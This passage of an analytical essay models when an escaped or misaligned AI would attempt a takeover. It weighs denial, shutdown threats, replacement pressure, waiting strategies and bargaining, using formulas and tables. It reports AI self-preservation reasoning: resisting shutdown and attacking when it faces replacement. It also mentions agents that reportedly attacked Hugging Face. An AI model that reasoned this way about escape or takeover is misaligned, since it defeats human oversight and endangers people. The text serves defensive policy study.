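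An AI has less need to choose between targets, because it can run more copies of itself. With enough computers, it can pursue both targets for a total of 100. But an escaped AI would run short of computing power. While computing power is scarce, the AI has to decide whether to use it for breaking into a power company, earning money or improving itself, and a well-defended target may not be worth the effort.

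Governments and cloud companies could try to limit the computing power available to an escaped AI. Franco wants the United States to strengthen its "know your customer" guidance for exports of computing equipment. Similar checks on people who rent computers would make it harder for an AI to use a false identity, but would not stop it from using machines it had already broken into.

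## Whether denial can replace retaliation against an AI

Retaliation seems unlikely to deter an AI that can copy itself and may not value anything people could threaten. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher suggests that resilience could deter it instead, by making a takeover harder to plan. He limits this claim to AIs that deliberately oppose human control, and to cases where governments' emergency measures are credible.

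Making a takeover harder to plan might lower the AI's chance of success, or it might only make the AI less sure what that chance is. Uncertainty alone would not deter an AI that cares only about the average outcome. If it thought its chance was equally likely to be 20% or 80%, it would act as if the chance were 50%. To deter such an AI, resilience therefore has to make success less likely or failure worse.

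### What an AI loses by failing

The basic formula from the first section assumes that an attacker who fails ends up with nothing. An AI might lose less than that, because people may not notice the attempt or may let the AI keep running afterwards. Leaving aside the cost of fighting and any further punishment, an AI attempts a takeover if

p(B − V) > (1 − p)dV

As before, p is the chance of success, B is the value of success and V is what the AI's present situation is worth to it. The new quantity, d, is the chance that the AI loses all of V if its attempt fails. The left side is the AI's expected gain from trying, and the right side is its expected loss. If d is 1, the condition simplifies to pB > V, which is the basic formula without the terms for fighting costs and punishment.

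In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) compares the AI's choice to that of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. Suppose her present life is worth 10 to her and a rich life on the run is worth 15. If she would certainly lose everything by failing, her expected gain is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and her expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she stays honest. If the company notices only one failed attempt in five, her expected loss drops to 1, so she tries it.

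Carlsmith, a philosopher, adds that the employee may dislike lying and stealing in themselves, which the formula leaves out. If that dislike lowers the value of success by 4, she expects to gain only 0.5 and stays honest even with the poor security. He points out that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Denial makes seizing power difficult for an AI, and its developers can try to teach it during training that doing so is wrong.

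### Modest and vast ambitions

The table applies the formula to two imaginary AIs. A takeover would give the modest AI only slightly more of what it wants than it has now, and the ambitious AI a thousand times more.

| AI | B | V | d | Attempts a takeover if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 12 | 10 | 1 | 83% |
| Modest | 12 | 10 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Modest | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Ambitious | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% |
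| Ambitious | 10,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| Ambitious | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

If it were certain to lose everything by failing, the modest AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 83%, and defenders might well be able to keep it below that. The ambitious AI would refrain only if its chance were below one in a thousand, and no defender could be confident of keeping a very capable opponent's chance that low.

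Gruetzemacher's claim is therefore quite plausible for AIs with modest aims. Carlsmith argues that the classic warnings about AI assume a system so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have almost no reason to worry about failure, so even a tiny gain from takeover would motivate it. His earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the extra certainty raises the value of its situation from 10 to 10.01, the AI would take over if success were guaranteed. But if it would certainly lose everything by failing, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure of winning, so even a fairly weak defence could deter it.

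Real AIs might have open-ended goals or want only a moderate amount of something. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that power would be more useful to an AI with open-ended goals. It also discusses the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that disempowering humanity has expected drawbacks as well as benefits, so a misaligned AI would not necessarily attempt it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future, but he warns that developers might do so by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might conclude that it should minimise harm for all time.

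The prize may also be worth less than it seems. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who wants to rule a flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that had to wreck the power grid to win would face a similar problem. It might also need help from AIs with different goals, and would then have to share the prize with them. If it had to divide a prize worth 10,000 equally among ten AIs, it would need a 1% chance of success, instead of 0.1%, to make the attempt worthwhile. That is still very low, so a society that feared such an AI would have to be able to stop it and could not rely on deterring it.

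### How society's weaknesses change the odds

An AI's chance of success depends on its opponents as much as on its own abilities. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) gives the example of biological weapons, where the skill an AI would need to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself against them. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to worry only about superintelligence. A system that was mediocre at most things could be dangerous if it was very good at something society had little protection against.

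This is a good argument for hardening several kinds of system instead of perfecting one. If a country can't detect an engineered disease, excellent computer security might only lead an AI to attack with one instead. Similarly, in the Taiwan illustration, coastal defences made a blockade China's best option.

Sotala also distinguishes between the ability to dominate the world and the ability to kill ten million people or more. An AI might have only the second. Defences that made a takeover hopeless would then still leave it able to cause a catastrophe, perhaps in a failed takeover attempt. Sotala suggests that a rogue AI might instead want only enough independence to protect itself from more powerful AIs, which it could consider achievable long before a takeover.

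### Why denial still needs a consequence

In the rows of the table where d is 0, the AI has nothing to lose, so it tries whatever its chances are, which is a serious problem for denial. If an AI can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so a defence that stops 99% of attacks would probably fail. AI has already made it cheap to try to break into computers, so many attempts are realistic there.

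The result changes a lot if some failures end the attempts. The next table assumes that an AI makes up to 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, and that people catch and disable it after each failure with probability d.

| Chance that a failure stops the AI (d) | Chance that the AI ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% |

Catching one failure in twenty reduces the AI's overall chance of success by almost three-quarters, without making any single attempt harder. The attempts would not be fully independent, because defenders could repair the weakness that an attempt revealed and the AI could learn from its mistakes.

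To raise d, people have to notice the attempt, work out which AI made it, and respond. If they notice half of all failed attempts and act on 40% of those, d is only 0.2. Noticing can't be taken for granted, since OpenAI took more than a week to find out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A company might also be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model after an attempt that did little damage. It might instead correct the particular behaviour and put the model back to work, in which case the AI would have lost very little.

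Denial therefore reduces the need for retaliation, but some sanctions are still needed. These can be much milder than nuclear retaliation. Switching off an AI, retraining it or taking away its access protects people directly, whatever effect it has on other AIs. A government has good reason to do these things after an attack has failed, so the threat to do them is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a city. But the government can do them only if its defence has held, because it could not switch off an AI that had already seized control.

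### An AI facing replacement

The threat of losing V deters only an AI that has something to lose. Gruetzemacher warns that systems which know their developer will soon replace them may take large risks, particularly if the successor is unlikely to share their goals. In the formula, the prospect of replacement lowers V. If V falls from 10 to 1, the modest AI needs only an 8% chance of success instead of 83%. If V falls to 0, it will accept any chance of success. AI companies often release a new model within months of the last one, so an AI that cared about being replaced could face this prospect very early.

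*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the effect mathematically. An AI earns one unit of reward in each period, and values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's. People may shut it down at any time. If the AI takes over, it ends the risk of shutdown but loses one period's reward and may suffer some damage. With no risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth 100 units to the AI. With a 1% risk in each period, cooperating is worth only about 50, while taking over is worth 99 minus the damage. The AI therefore prefers to take over unless the damage exceeds about 49 units.

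Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, so his model leaves out denial, but a chance of failure is easy to add. The table is based on the assumptions that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown and that the takeover causes no damage.

| Risk of shutdown in each period if the AI cooperates | Value of cooperating | Chance of success that makes takeover worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | None is high enough |
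| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

As the table shows, a government that is always ready to switch AIs off can weaken its own deterrence. The threat of shutdown deters an AI only if shutdown depends on what the AI does. If cooperative AIs are shut down almost as often as hostile ones, an AI has little to gain by cooperating, and even a small chance of taking over becomes attractive. False alarms have the same effect because they punish an AI that has done nothing wrong.

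Each side's precautions can also give the other more reason to strike. Saklakov argues that peace cannot last if an AI has nothing to lose by attacking, because a rational government would expect the attack and shut the AI down first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this as a security dilemma, in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down.

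An AI's patience also affects whether it would try to take over. If it valued each period's reward at only 90% of the previous one's, a 1% risk of shutdown would not be enough to make it take over, even if doing so had no downside. A developer might therefore make an AI safer by giving it short-term goals. A developer could also store a retired model's files instead of deleting them, so that the AI could still hope to run again. That would help only if the AI cared about running again and believed the developer might allow it, and the developer would also have to protect the stored files from theft.

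#### Competition between AIs

Other AIs can put the same pressure on a system as its developer does. Sotala describes two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each might therefore act despite slim chances, because it expected them to get worse. Some scholars explain Russia's invasion of Ukraine in a similar way.

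In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build systems that are not yet very capable. Several of these systems try to break free despite poor odds and cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. Strong defences would probably prevent a takeover here, but they would not deter the attempts.

### An AI that can wait

A patient AI creates the opposite problem. It may behave well for years because it expects its chances to improve as companies buy more robots and hand over more decisions. Suppose the ambitious AI has a 10% chance of success today and expects a 90% chance in five years. An attack today is worth about 1,000 to it, far more than the 10 it gets from cooperating. But an attack in five years is worth about 9,000, so it waits.

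If an AI cooperates, observers might conclude that the defences have deterred it when they have only postponed its attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments, companies and the public complacent. They might then let the defences decay, which would give a waiting AI its chance to attack. The Swiss army had trouble staying ready for six years, and defences against AI might have to last much longer.

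Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developer might replace it or discover its plans. If the risk is 30% each year, the AI has a 17% chance of lasting five years. The later attack is then worth about 1,500 today, and the AI still waits. If the yearly risk is 40%, the value falls to about 700 and the AI does better by attacking immediately.

Replacing AI models frequently weakens deterrence, but it may still be useful because it could push a hostile AI into acting early, while people can still defeat it. A failed attempt would also warn them about later systems. This is a dangerous way to get a warning, since Sotala points out that failed attempts could kill millions. It makes sense only if early models are too weak to do that much damage, which is a reason to have the defences ready before models become more capable.

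### AIs that do not weigh the consequences

Deterrence requires an opponent that compares its options. Carlsmith lists several conditions an AI has to meet before it would seek power in the way people usually fear. It has to make plans and stick to them, recognise that taking power is an option, and care about outcomes far enough ahead that it would have time to use that power. He thinks some AI agents already meet many of these conditions, and he expects developers to build more such agents because they are useful.

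An AI that met none of the conditions would be unlikely to attempt a takeover, but it could still do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to find out how a test worked. A system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes would gain little from taking over the world. It also has little reason to care if someone switches it off in an hour, so the threat of shutdown may not stop it from breaking into a computer to finish the task.

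Some AIs might weigh the consequences but get them wrong, as Russia's leaders probably did in 2022. An AI could overlook a hidden alarm or misjudge how quickly engineers would disconnect a data centre.

Defences can still stop an AI in all of these cases, so it makes sense to choose them by how well they would work in an attack and to treat any deterrent effect as a bonus.

### Making cooperation worth more

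People can also make takeover less attractive by raising V, the value of the AI's present situation. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how much the AI values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. An AI that could not be sure of defeating humanity would have less reason to fight than an extremely powerful one. He suggested that developers who cannot make an AI reliably safe could at least build one whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what it gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

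This works well for modest AIs. If V rises from 10 to 11.9, the modest AI in the earlier example would have to be more than 99% sure of success to attempt a takeover. For the ambitious AI, raising V from 10 to 1,000 would increase the chance of success it needs only from 0.1% to 10%, and people would have to give it a tenth of what it could get by taking over. Shulman's suggestion is therefore more useful for deciding which AIs to build than for persuading an AI that already wants everything not to take over.

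An acceptable arrangement might include computing time for an AI's own projects, or a promise not to delete it. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith adds that people may have moral reasons to treat AIs well, apart from safety. One reader who commented on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expected the values of such AIs to overlap so little with human values that peaceful alternatives would be worth almost nothing to them. The reader also doubted that people could successfully commit to sharing resources. If that is right, V stays close to zero whatever people offer. The objection is weaker for an AI with a simple material goal, such as more paperclips, because people can supply paperclips without sharing the goal.

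#### Would either side keep an agreement?

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, studies agreements using a standard model from research on war. Two sides compete for resources worth 1, and a war would destroy 20% of them. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any agreement that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

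The agreement fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting. Together they would need 1.12, but there is only 1 to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements would be unusually likely between people and AIs. Nobody has fought such a war, and scores on tests of AI ability don't show how likely an AI is to win one. People might underestimate the AI because they are used to it obeying them, and both sides would have reason to bluff.

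Even an agreement that suits both sides today may not last. Goldstein expects AIs to keep improving, so an AI that accepts 40% of the resources now could demand more later. People who foresee this might prefer to fight while they are still stronger. The AI also has to trust people, but a new government or owner might cancel what the previous one promised.

Some concessions also make the AI more powerful. Goldstein's examples are letting an AI improve itself and giving up the ability to switch it off. Extra computing power could have the same effect. Suppose the modest AI has an 80% chance of success and is therefore just deterred. People give it more computing power, which raises V from 10 to 11 but also raises its chance of success to 95%. An attack is now worthwhile, because the AI needs a 92% chance. A safer concession would be something the AI wants but cannot use in a takeover.

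Goldstein proposes better measurement of what AIs can do, a cap on how fast they improve, and perhaps citizenship for AIs or a democratic state of their own. Measurement and a cap would directly address the disagreements and the shifts in power. Citizenship is much more speculative, and it would be hard to decide how many votes to give software that can copy itself. His model also applies only to AIs with roughly human abilities. An AI that could win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to negotiate.

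#### Paying for threats

Many people would object that an agreement of this kind rewards threats. If dangerous AIs get better treatment than harmless ones, an AI has a reason to appear dangerous, and it can ask for more later. Germany, for example, kept planning an invasion of Switzerland after the two countries made a trade agreement in August 1940.

The objection applies mainly to concessions that people make after a threat. A developer could avoid much of the problem by offering every model the same terms from the start and withdrawing them from any model that attempted a takeover. An AI would then gain nothing by making threats and would have more to lose by carrying them out. The developer would have to keep to those terms even when an AI seemed dangerous enough to demand better ones, which would be hardest when the defences were weak.
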